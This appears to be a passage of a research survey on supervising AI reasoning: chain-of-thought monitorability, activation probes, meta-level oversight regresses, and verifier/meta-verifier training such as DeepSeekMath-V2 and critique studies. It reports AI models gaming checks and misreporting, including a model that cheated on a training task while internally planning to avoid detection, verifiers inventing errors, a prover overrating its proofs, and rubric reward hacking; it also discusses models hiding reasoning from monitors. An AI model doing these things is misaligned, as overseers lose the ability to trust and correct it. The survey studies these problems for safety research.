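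The case for not rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning starts with how useful that reasoning is to overseers now. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose writers included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gives a reason to expect this. Developers train a model's outputs to look acceptable but don't usually supervise its reasoning directly, so the reasoning can show things that the model has learned to leave out of its outputs.

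Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they run standard tests of monitorability and publish the results with each model. Google cites an accident of its own as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

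Under this policy, trainers give up the chance to correct bad reasoning where they can see it, which was the point of process feedback. Leaving the text alone also doesn't stop models from writing down less of their thinking as pretraining improves. If that happens, trainers may have to intervene to keep the text informative.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, whether that output is good or bad:

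information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

Suppose a model is equally likely to accept or refuse a request, so a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its decision. If the chain of thought lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information. A model rewarded for this information can't raise its reward by hiding a bad intention that affects its output, because hiding it would make the output harder to predict. The method also needs no labels for good and bad thoughts, and no monitor that the model could fool.

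Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on made-up documents. The method made all three more monitorable. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning.

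These results are encouraging, especially for the model that had been trained against a monitor. But predicting an output is easier than explaining it. In the loan experiment, a chain of thought that ended "so I will reject this application" would predict the decision perfectly without revealing that the decision was based on the applicant's nationality. The method is therefore meant to improve monitorability, though it may also improve faithfulness.

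Trainers can also reward claims that a program can check, as Kim and colleagues did in chess. Their models' moves came to depend more on the written analysis, the reverse of what happened at Google. The results probably differ because of what the reward measured. The chess models lost marks for giving a win rate that disagreed with the chess engine Stockfish and for leaving the win rate out, so omitting a claim didn't help. Scoring each step in mathematics gives some of the same protection when the judge can tell that a step is wrong. No program can check a model's intentions in this way, and the evidence is clearest against penalizing a model for admitting to a bad one.

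### Reading the activations instead

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will need another way to observe the process. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared ordinary models with models that reason in a few lists of numbers instead of words. They tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words. Losing the text may therefore be less harmful than it sounds, at least for people who can inspect the activations.

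Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its priorities partly for this reason. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how a network works, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

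When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders, the translation tool described earlier, and found that the model was internally thinking about how to avoid detection, though it had not put this in writing.

Good test scores can still make such tools look better than they are. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, simple programs that detect a particular concept in a model's activations. The probes detected whether the model's reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning. A program given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what was already written there.

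Interfering with the activations is a better test. Li and colleagues cancelled the pattern found by the probe for identifying a flaw, and the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Cancelling random patterns changed the verdict in between 5 and 11 cases. This suggests the pattern influenced the verdict somewhat, but the difference is close to what chance could produce.

Activations could in principle provide process feedback that doesn't depend on what the model writes. But adding a tool's readings of them to the reward would probably bring back the original problem. Training could favour activations that the tool doesn't flag, just as it favoured reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts, and people would find that even harder to notice.

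It seems safer to use the readings to find and fix the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. Developers who know which data caused a fault can correct the data without rewarding the model for what its activations look like.

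## Why does a separate supervising level leave something unsupervised?

In most of the experiments described so far, a person, a reward model or a checking program outside the system in training gave the feedback on reasoning. Abram Demski considers building this job into the learner, so that one correction could cover many similar mistakes. In the obvious designs, the learner either learns nothing from the corrections or has a part that they cannot change.

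### Striking out hypotheses by hand

In the simplest design, a person looks through a Bayesian learner's hypotheses and deletes the bad ones. The earlier example of the button and the wire showed that deleting one bad hypothesis can strengthen a similar one. Demski explains why in *Learning Normativity*, using Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction whose hypotheses are computer programs. A program's opening part, its *prefix*, can change the programming language for everything that follows. Programs with the same prefix therefore have a kind of shared origin, so finding that one is bad is a reason to suspect the others.

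Suppose programs A and B share a suspect origin and C comes from somewhere else:

| Program | Origin | Weight before | Weight after deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suspect | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | Suspect | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| C | Other | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The remaining weights must add up to 1, so the learner divides each by 0.6. The suspect origin has less weight than before, but only because it has lost a member. B has gained weight, and C is still twice as likely as B. The learner has inferred nothing about B from discovering that a closely related program was bad.

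A learner that did draw a conclusion might cut B's weight by three quarters, to 0.05. After rescaling, B's weight would be 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 0.11. But the size of that cut depends on what bad programs tend to have in common, and hypotheses that only predict data don't describe that.

The usual mathematical guarantees don't help either. A Bayesian learner has a *regret bound*, which limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of the best hypothesis on its list. If that hypothesis started with weight w, the learner's total extra error is at most log₂(1 ÷ w) bits, however much data arrives. For B, which started at 0.2, this is 2.3 bits. Demski points out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that no such bound exists for feedback about hypotheses, because the theory deals only with predicting observations. Even after many corrections, there is no guarantee about how the learner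 would treat the next bad program.

### A second level that learns from corrections

The next design adds *meta-level hypotheses*, which predict whether object-level hypotheses are bad. People label some of the object-level programs. Meta-level hypotheses that predict these labels well gain weight, and the learner uses them to judge programs that nobody has inspected, so a label on A can now count against B.

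But several meta-level hypotheses may fit the same label:

| Meta-level hypothesis | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from A's origin are bad | Bad | Bad | Fine |
| Only A is bad | Bad | Fine | Fine |
| Programs that compete with B are bad | Bad | Fine | Bad |

All three hypotheses predict that A is bad, so labelling A leaves their relative odds unchanged. A person could rule out the bottom one by inspecting C and labelling it fine, but that would not rule out a version that rejects B's competitors unless a person is going to inspect them. This version predicts every human label correctly, much as the button hypothesis predicts every reward.

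A person who suspected this would want to tell the system that it is judging programs wrongly, but the two-level design doesn't allow that feedback, because people can label only the object-level programs. Demski writes that, without some reason to think otherwise, meta-level hypotheses are "just as often malign" as object-level ones.

That is assumed rather than measured. A hypothesis that only sorts programs into good and bad may have fewer chances to do harm than one that chooses actions. But its errors can spread further, because a bad meta-level hypothesis can remove good object-level hypotheses and protect bad ones.

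The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues included a mild case of an unsupervised supervisor. Training changed the chess model to suit a judge that seemed to favour a self-questioning style, but nothing corrected the judge.

### B-brains and metareasoning

AI researchers were designing systems with a supervising level long before language models. *B-Brains*, a section of Marvin Minsky's 1980s book *The Society of Mind*, describes a mind in two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain can make the A-brain stop repeating itself, or take a broader view when it gets lost in detail. It can do this without knowing the A-brain's goals, just as a management consultant can assess how clients think without knowing every detail of their profession.

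This ignorance can also lead to mistakes. When the A-brain is adding up a long column of numbers, the B-brain may take the repetition for a loop and interfere. Minsky suggests that this could make a person complain of being bored.

Minsky saw no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on. But a C-brain that sees only the B-brain knows even less about the column of numbers. It might notice frequent interruptions, but it couldn't tell whether they were mistakes without knowing what the A-brain was trying to do.

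Researchers on *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning, use a similar arrangement. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, separate doing (the ground level) from reasoning (the object level) and metareasoning (the meta-level). The meta-level monitors the reasoning and controls it. In the classic version, which they take from Russell and Wefald, it decides whether to act on the current plan or keep thinking. More thinking is worthwhile if

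expected improvement in the plan > cost of the delay

A delivery robot should plan for another minute if that is expected to shorten its journey by three minutes, but should leave if the expected saving is only 20 seconds.

The quality of the decision depends on the estimate of the improvement, and Cox and Raja's diagram has nothing above the meta-level to check that estimate. Some systems record their past metareasoning choices and the performance that followed. This gives the meta-level feedback on its results, which would show if its estimates were usually too high. It wouldn't expose a bad method of estimating that happened to have worked so far.

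Cox and Raja also describe Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to explain unusual events in stories. When an explanation fails, the program passes a record of its reasoning to a learning component, which works out why the reasoning failed and sets goals for further learning. The story-understanding part therefore gets feedback on its reasoning, but in Cox and Raja's account nothing examines the learning component's reasoning in the same way.

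A further level could check the meta-level's estimates, but it would need computing time too. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that the meta-level's decision is often harder than the object-level one. Working out which positions a chess program should examine can take a great deal of computation, so chess programs use simple rules, such as a limit on how far ahead to look.

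Russell and Subramanian recommend looking for the program that will perform best overall on a given machine, rather than the best way of thinking about each decision. This ends the regress inside the machine, but its designers must then judge the program, and for that they need a correct measure of performance. It is reasonable to expect such a measure for sorting mail, one of the paper's examples, but Demski is concerned with systems for which nobody has one.

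### Deciding how to decide

Economists face a similar regress when they model people who can't work everything out. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a choice between $100 and an amount that is hard to calculate, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed to choose correctly, but may not know what it implies.

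Someone who can't find the best action for a problem may not find the best method for tackling it either, even if an economist assumes they will. The economist could add ways of choosing a method, such as buying a book of algorithms, but the person may be unsure about those as well.

Lipman asks whether any set of options already includes every way of resolving a person's uncertainty about those same options. The original actions are level 0, the methods for choosing among them are level 1, the methods for choosing a method are level 2, and so on. In general, no finite level is enough, because each new level brings new uncertainty.

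Even all the finite levels together aren't enough, because a procedure could use one computation that first becomes available at level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, without end. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore treats the whole infinite collection of levels as a new starting point, adds more levels on top, and repeats this as often as necessary. Lipman proves that a long enough sequence reaches a *fixed point*, where another level would add nothing.

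The proof needs a limit on how much any one computation can reveal. Without it, there would always be some procedures for which the model could not describe the person's uncertainty.

In this result, the economist builds the infinite levels as part of a model. The person in the example doesn't have to work through them, and at the fixed point chooses whatever looks best. Lipman allows that this perception may be seriously flawed. A regress can therefore reach a fixed point even though the final judgement is wrong, so the theorem offers little assurance to anyone relying on an overseer. People in everyday life also stop after finitely many levels, and Lin (2014) describes the remaining problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

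### The regress as an argument

The regress of oversight has these premises:

1. Any part of a system that learns may come to rely on a malign hypothesis, which fits its training data but pursues something the trainers would reject.
2. People should therefore rely on a learning part only if something checks how it works.
3. Everything that does the checking also learns.
4. Only a separate part on a higher level can check a given part.
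5. The system has finitely many levels.

If people rely on every level, they rely on a top level that should have a check but doesn't. A meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors reported by another model are real, adds a level, but the top level still has no check.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are objectionable in themselves from those that reveal some other fault in a theory. The regress of oversight is mainly the second kind. A system with two levels already has an unchecked judge, so the argument doesn't depend on any objection to infinity. With infinitely many levels, every judge would have another above it, but nobody could train infinitely many separate judges.

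Avoiding the conclusion means giving up one of the premises. For example, a simple, fixed program could do some of the checking, or the parts could check one another.

### Wrong standards and bad judges

Demski's 2020 post describes two problems that recur at each level. One is that nobody can specify the right standard. Designers who can't write down what people value might have a machine learn it instead, but they would still have to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there could lead to wireheading or manipulation. If the machine learns how to learn, they need to specify a standard for that, and so on. This would be a problem even if every component did exactly what its designers specified.

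The other problem is that nobody can trust the meta-level to apply its standard, even if the standard is perfect. A meta-level trained to apply it could agree with every training example and still depart from the standard in other cases. AI researchers call this an *inner alignment* problem.

The teacher who believes that digits cancel has the wrong standard. A teacher who understands fractions but takes bribes to approve bad working is a bad judge. Better textbooks would help the first teacher but not the second.

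Adding levels probably helps more with setting standards than with making sure the judges are trustworthy. Each added level seems useful to Demski because people can often give useful guidance on how to learn something they can't specify directly. But another judge helps only if it is trustworthy. A malign judge at the top could approve malign judges below it, which could approve malign answers.

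People can also give guidance on only a few levels of supervision. A teacher can say whether 1/5 is the right answer, whether striking out digits is a valid method, and perhaps whether a colleague marks methods sensibly, but few teachers could give much guidance on how to train the people who inspect the marking.

Demski therefore wants feedback at one level to inform the others. If the higher levels received almost no feedback, they would remain very uncertain about how to learn, so the lower levels could hardly learn.

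### When the regress would be harmless

Huemer (2016) observes that disputes over infinite regresses are usually about whether the regress is vicious or benign. A regress of overseers could be benign if each one were simpler, or easier to check, than the one below it. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines of code, its checker has 1,000, and a third program of ten lines can catch any fault in the checker. A person can read those ten lines and see that they are right, so nobody needs a fourth program.

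Supervising a task is sometimes easier than doing it. For example, a program that checks whether a chess move is legal is much simpler than one that plays chess well. But Russell and Subramanian's observation about meta-level decisions suggests that supervising can also be harder.

Making an overseer simpler can make it worse at its job. The B-brain needs little knowledge because it ignores the A-brain's goals, but ignoring those goals is also why it interrupts the addition. A good judge of business plans probably has to understand business, and if it learns about business from data, it may be as hard to inspect as the system it judges.

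The top level could instead be a fixed rule that doesn't learn. A comment on the LessWrong post *embedded self justification or something like that* describes the highest meta-level as a ceiling that an agent typically can't question, because it is just what the algorithm is programmed to do. A fixed rule can't pick up a malign hypothesis during training, but it can be wrong from the start, in which case the levels below will learn to satisfy it anyway. Whole-process feedback wouldn't correct the rule, since Demski asks for such feedback only on parts that can adapt. The designers would have to get the rule right themselves.

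### Could the judge also judge itself?

A reader who commented on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* thought the problem sounded fairly manageable. The system could log its thoughts, and a component could read the log, judge it and modify the system, occasionally including the component itself. The reader worried that this might need too much computation, or that the system might accidentally remove its own ability to make good changes. But neither obstacle seemed insurmountable to the reader, who guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve the whole problem in a few years.

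A single meta-level can't monitor its own operation independently, so Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, has two meta-levels monitor and repair each other. The test system controlled a simulated vehicle that collected treasure, avoided ditches and recharged itself. Faults could affect any part of the control software, including the parts that detected faults.

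The training had three phases. Each meta-level first learned what the vehicle's software normally did in a protected environment. The meta-levels then took turns watching each other detect and repair faults in that software. In the third phase, attacks could occur anywhere, and each meta-level recognised and repaired faults in the other using what it had learned. They made repairs by replacing the faulty component with a trusted backup. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) notes that an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once to avoid detection.

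The method protects a system that was already working properly. If a malign hypothesis were present in the protected environment from the start, the monitors would learn to treat its behaviour as normal, and might even restore the hypothesis if something removed it. The system has no unmonitored meta-level, but it still depends on people having chosen a safe environment and sound backups.

Demski agreed with the reader that whole-process feedback might not be a very large obstacle on its own. Demski had raised the issue mainly because readers might think that adding a meta-level would solve it. For Demski, the difficulty is how such a system should update its beliefs. Each hypothesis would include claims about the world and about how to evaluate hypotheses, including itself.

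Suppose hypotheses X, Y and Z each have a third of the weight, and X includes the claim that Z is untrustworthy. The system then observes something that was twice as likely under X as under Y or Z. Bayes' rule raises X to 1/2 and lowers Y and Z to 1/4 each. But X now has more weight, so its claim about Z should also count for more, which would push Z below Y. This conflicts with Bayes' rule, which keeps the odds between Y and Z the same because both gave the observation the same probability. If Z also includes a claim in favour of Y, then Y should lose some support too, which leads to further changes. Minsky similarly warned that if an A-brain and a B-brain watch each other too closely, the whole system might become unstable.

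Hypotheses that rate themselves cause another difficulty. Suppose there are only two, and each gives itself full marks and the other none. The system sets each hypothesis's weight to the average mark it receives, counting each mark in proportion to the current weight of the hypothesis that gave it. If the weights start at 60% and 40%, they stay there, as do weights of 99% and 1%. Any starting weights would stay the same, so the marks provide no information about which hypothesis is better.

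A system that judges itself needs both outside feedback and a good starting point. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski sketches a design called recursive quantilizers and hopes that a system that starts out benign would interpret people's corrections sensibly and keep improving. One that starts out malign could reinterpret the same corrections to suit its own aims.

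## Does it help to train a second model to check the supervisor?

Adding a second checker could make the first more reliable, though the second checker would itself need checking. DeepSeek tried this in November 2025 with a system that writes mathematical proofs. The company had dropped process reward models while building R1, partly because of reward hacking. But a proof often has no final answer to check against an answer key, so something has to judge the reasoning.

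### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal error. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The verifier's reward was

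reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the verifier sets out its analysis and score as instructed, and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gives it 1, the reward is 0.5.

This is output feedback on a judge, and it has the usual weakness. The formula doesn't account for whether the reported errors exist, so a verifier that correctly guesses a proof is bad can invent a flaw and still earn full reward.

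To fix this, experts read the verifier's analyses and rated them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then changed the verifier's reward to

reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, and the experts give it 0. If the meta-verifier rates analyses correctly, the rewards are:

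| Verifier's score | Error it reports | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Digits don't cancel | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 64 isn't a multiple of 16 (false) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward. Training a model on a judge's ratings tends to raise those ratings whether or not the work improves. Ratings from the experts would have been much better evidence.

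It is also unclear how often a verifier exploits this weakness. The TIPS judges described earlier earned rewards only for correct verdicts, yet most became much better at locating errors.

### Replacing the human labels

As the system's proofs improved, the remaining mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
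2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports an error several times, and the analysis stands if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If nobody has found a genuine error, it gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

Some made-up numbers show why repetition helps. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one of ten will find it. If one meta-assessment is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, as the next section explains.

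The meta-verifier only catches false alarms. If every analysis misses a flaw, the meta-verifier has nothing to check, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1. Training on that label then teaches the verifier to approve the mistake.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but give no figures. The levels were also not very separate by this stage. The team had trained the verifier on both sets of expert ratings, so one model could do both jobs, and each round's proof-writer started as a copy of the verifier.

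### Paying a model to admit its errors

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writer to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

reward = format × (0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × rating of its self-assessment)

With the right format and an otherwise good self-assessment, the reward works out like this:

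| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal error than for hiding it, whereas Google once accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts. But this holds only for errors that the verifier also finds. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the writer gets 0.76 for admitting the fatal flaw and 1 for claiming the proof is perfect.

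The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system kept 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

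Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own judgement. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the system usually identified real flaws in its proofs. The verifier was therefore good enough to guide a search and to recognise success on about 20 problems. Shao and colleagues don't compare the system with one trained without the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much the meta-verifier contributed.

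### The missing comparison

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for a different verifier. They trained one version of a model by rewarding only its verdict on whether a proof was valid, and another by rewarding the quality of its reasons as well. They tested both versions on 94 proofs that experts had judged and that neither had trained on.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
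|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Verdict rewarded | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Verdict and reasons rewarded | 72.1% | 66.1% |

Rewarding the reasons helped a little, but there were so few proofs that the improvement from 67.3% to 72.1% amounts to fewer than five of them. Rewarding the reasons also raised F1, which combines the two rates as in ProcessBench, from 66.4 to 69.0. F1 rose much more, to 82.1, after the team added repaired proofs and more expert labels to the training data and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks.

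The problem that worried DeepSeek is real. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. When its reasons also had to agree with the experts' reasons, the figure dropped to 55.1%. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12.3 points.

Kong and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their meta-verifier, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. As a verifier, the same model rejected only 32.0% of invalid proofs for the right reasons. The meta-verifier did better because it could see an analysis of each proof by an expert, who had already done most of the hard work. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from expert ratings, but its task was much harder because it had no expert analysis to consult when it judged a new case.

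### Is it easier to judge a criticism?

Researchers train models as critics in the hope that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they had missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some, so someone still had to check its reports.

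Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a criticism is easier than criticising the original work, and whether a third level is easier still. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. At the first level of criticism, each person saw two other people's answers and working, commented on them and chose an answer. At the next level, each person also saw two of those criticisms.

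Each new level uses more people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes about the same total effort. The last column gives the better of two such votes, one among answers and one among first-level criticisms:

| Task | Answering | Criticising | Criticising criticisms | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
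| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Wen and colleagues take these results as support for their hypothesis. Accuracy rose at each level, and people were usually faster and more confident. But in four of the five tasks, the advantage over voting was at most one question out of 64, or about 1.6 points. The mathematics result is the only one that seems to show more than the benefit of pooling effort.

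The experiment also measured whether people chose the right answer to the original question, not whether they judged the criticisms correctly. Someone who reads four earlier attempts has had more help than someone who reads two, so a higher score doesn't prove the job itself is easier.

The researchers then had people judge an AI's answers and criticisms on questions that were too hard for most of them. In mathematics, people scored 43.8% on their own, 68.8% after reading the larger model's answers, and 70.3% after also reading its criticisms. Adding its criticisms of those criticisms lowered their score to 65.6%. Across two subjects and two models, this extra level of criticism lowered people's accuracy in three of the four cases.

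Models checking one another did worse. When Qwen2.5-14B was shown one right answer and one wrong one, it chose the right one 55.5% of the time as a first-level critic and 52.3% as a third-level critic, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer only about 1% of the time. Its criticisms mostly followed whatever the earlier answers agreed on. These models were small even for 2025, and nobody had trained them to check other models.

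### Separating the search from the check

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, compared the two jobs more directly. They asked gpt-oss-120b to judge either whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems or single errors that a model had reported in them. In randomly chosen pairs, gpt-oss-120b ranked a valid solution above an invalid one 68% of the time, and a real, serious error above a minor or invented one 90% of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, since some invented errors may be easy to dismiss, but the gap is large.

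Their system has one component search a solution for errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. A *validator*, which does the job of a meta-verifier, then checks each reported error 16 times. The system rejects the solution if the validator confirms a serious error often enough. Because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, Nie and colleagues limited how many of them the system could wrongly reject. With a limit of 5%, it rejected this share of the *invalid* solutions:

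| Test | Repeated votes on whole solutions | Search, then validation | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the test solutions, which probably inflates every method's results. Still, checking reported errors clearly beat getting more judgments of the whole solution. Training the validator didn't help on Hard2Verify because the untrained one already confirmed nearly all the errors the search found. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, a validator can't confirm errors that haven't been reported.

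With stronger models, the system also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

### Judging judges outside mathematics

Many AI judges only choose the better of two responses, which is simpler than marking a proof. A judge with bad reasons therefore still has a good chance of choosing correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, discussed earlier, gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A judge correctly preferred the first answer, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. A human critic had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

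For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 34%. The obvious remedy, asking another model whether a critique is sound, worked badly. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, untrained meta-judges did much better when they could compare the critique's main points with a human's:

| Meta-judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a human critique |
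|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained a *meta reward model* to predict the result of this comparison for examples that had no human critique. When they kept the model fixed, its accuracy gradually fell as training changed how the judge wrote. They prevented the decline by continually retraining the model on new critiques, still with human ones for comparison. Developers therefore need to keep retraining a meta-verifier as the judge changes.

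The gain in the judge's own accuracy was modest. Averaging the published scores on seven tests gives 63.4% with rewards for critiques and 61.6% without them. (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the scores in its own table.)

More recently, *EnGRICH* (2026) also extracts general criteria from human critiques and uses them to reward a judge's reasoning on examples where people recorded only which response was better. *Counsel* (2026) supplies human ratings of AI judges' critiques on tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions, so that others can train meta-judges for such tasks.

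With images, a simple rule can sometimes replace the second model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, had a verifier draw a box around whatever was wrong with a picture, then compared it with a correct box:

rating = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

If both boxes are 10 units square and one is 5 units to the right of the other, the rating is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. On a test of judging images, verifiers trained with this rule did as well as those whose written explanations a language model had checked. The rule was also about a thousand times faster to apply, and a verifier can't get a higher rating by writing a more persuasive explanation.

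The same team questioned DeepSeek's decision to multiply the rewards, because a verifier then gets no feedback on its explanation when its verdict is wrong. Rewarding verdicts and boxes separately raised accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another. But in the experiments on comparing responses, rewarding good critiques that led to wrong verdicts slightly lowered accuracy. The best way to combine the rewards probably depends on the task, and the choice has made little difference so far.

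Reward hacking can persist even with a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific questions while an AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. When the judge was weak, the rewards rose sharply but ratings from a more reliable panel rose much less. Rewards and panel ratings rose together when the judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that this stronger judge newly credited during training, and that share didn't shrink over time.

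### What the top checker depends on

Developers can also leave out human ratings of the judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. One language model answers questions, judges its own answers and then judges those judgements, and developers use the results to train it. This is cheaper than paying people to rate the judge, but if the model is wrong about something, it may well make the same mistake in all three roles.

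In the other systems, the top checker depends on outside information. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from expert ratings. Nie and colleagues trained their validator on solutions already known to be valid or invalid. If a solution was valid, any serious error reported in it had to be a false alarm. For invalid solutions, a model with access to a reference answer classified the reported errors as serious or not.

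Experts can also check the final results, if there are few enough to check. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier examined 214 attempted proofs in research mathematics and passed 17, and human experts accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share of bad proofs among those it passes could be as high as about 16%.

Outside information only helps if it is right. If DeepSeek's experts had believed, like the teacher in the earlier example, that digits cancel, both the verifier and the meta-verifier would have learned the mistake from them. A calculator would expose the mistake on 16/65, and some programs can check whole proofs, as a later section discusses. But no such tool can judge whether a message will comfort a friend who has lost a job, so the top checker would learn any mistake that all the human raters share.

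## How many levels of checking are worth having?

People can only rate work they understand. DeepSeek's experts could tell whether a reported error in a contest proof was real, but few people could say whether a country's economic policy was sound. Two proposals from 2018 are meant to extend human judgement to such tasks. People supervise the first system, and each trained system then helps a person supervise the next.

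### Chains that start with a person

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. Training then teaches the system to produce the combined answer by itself. The improved system can help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

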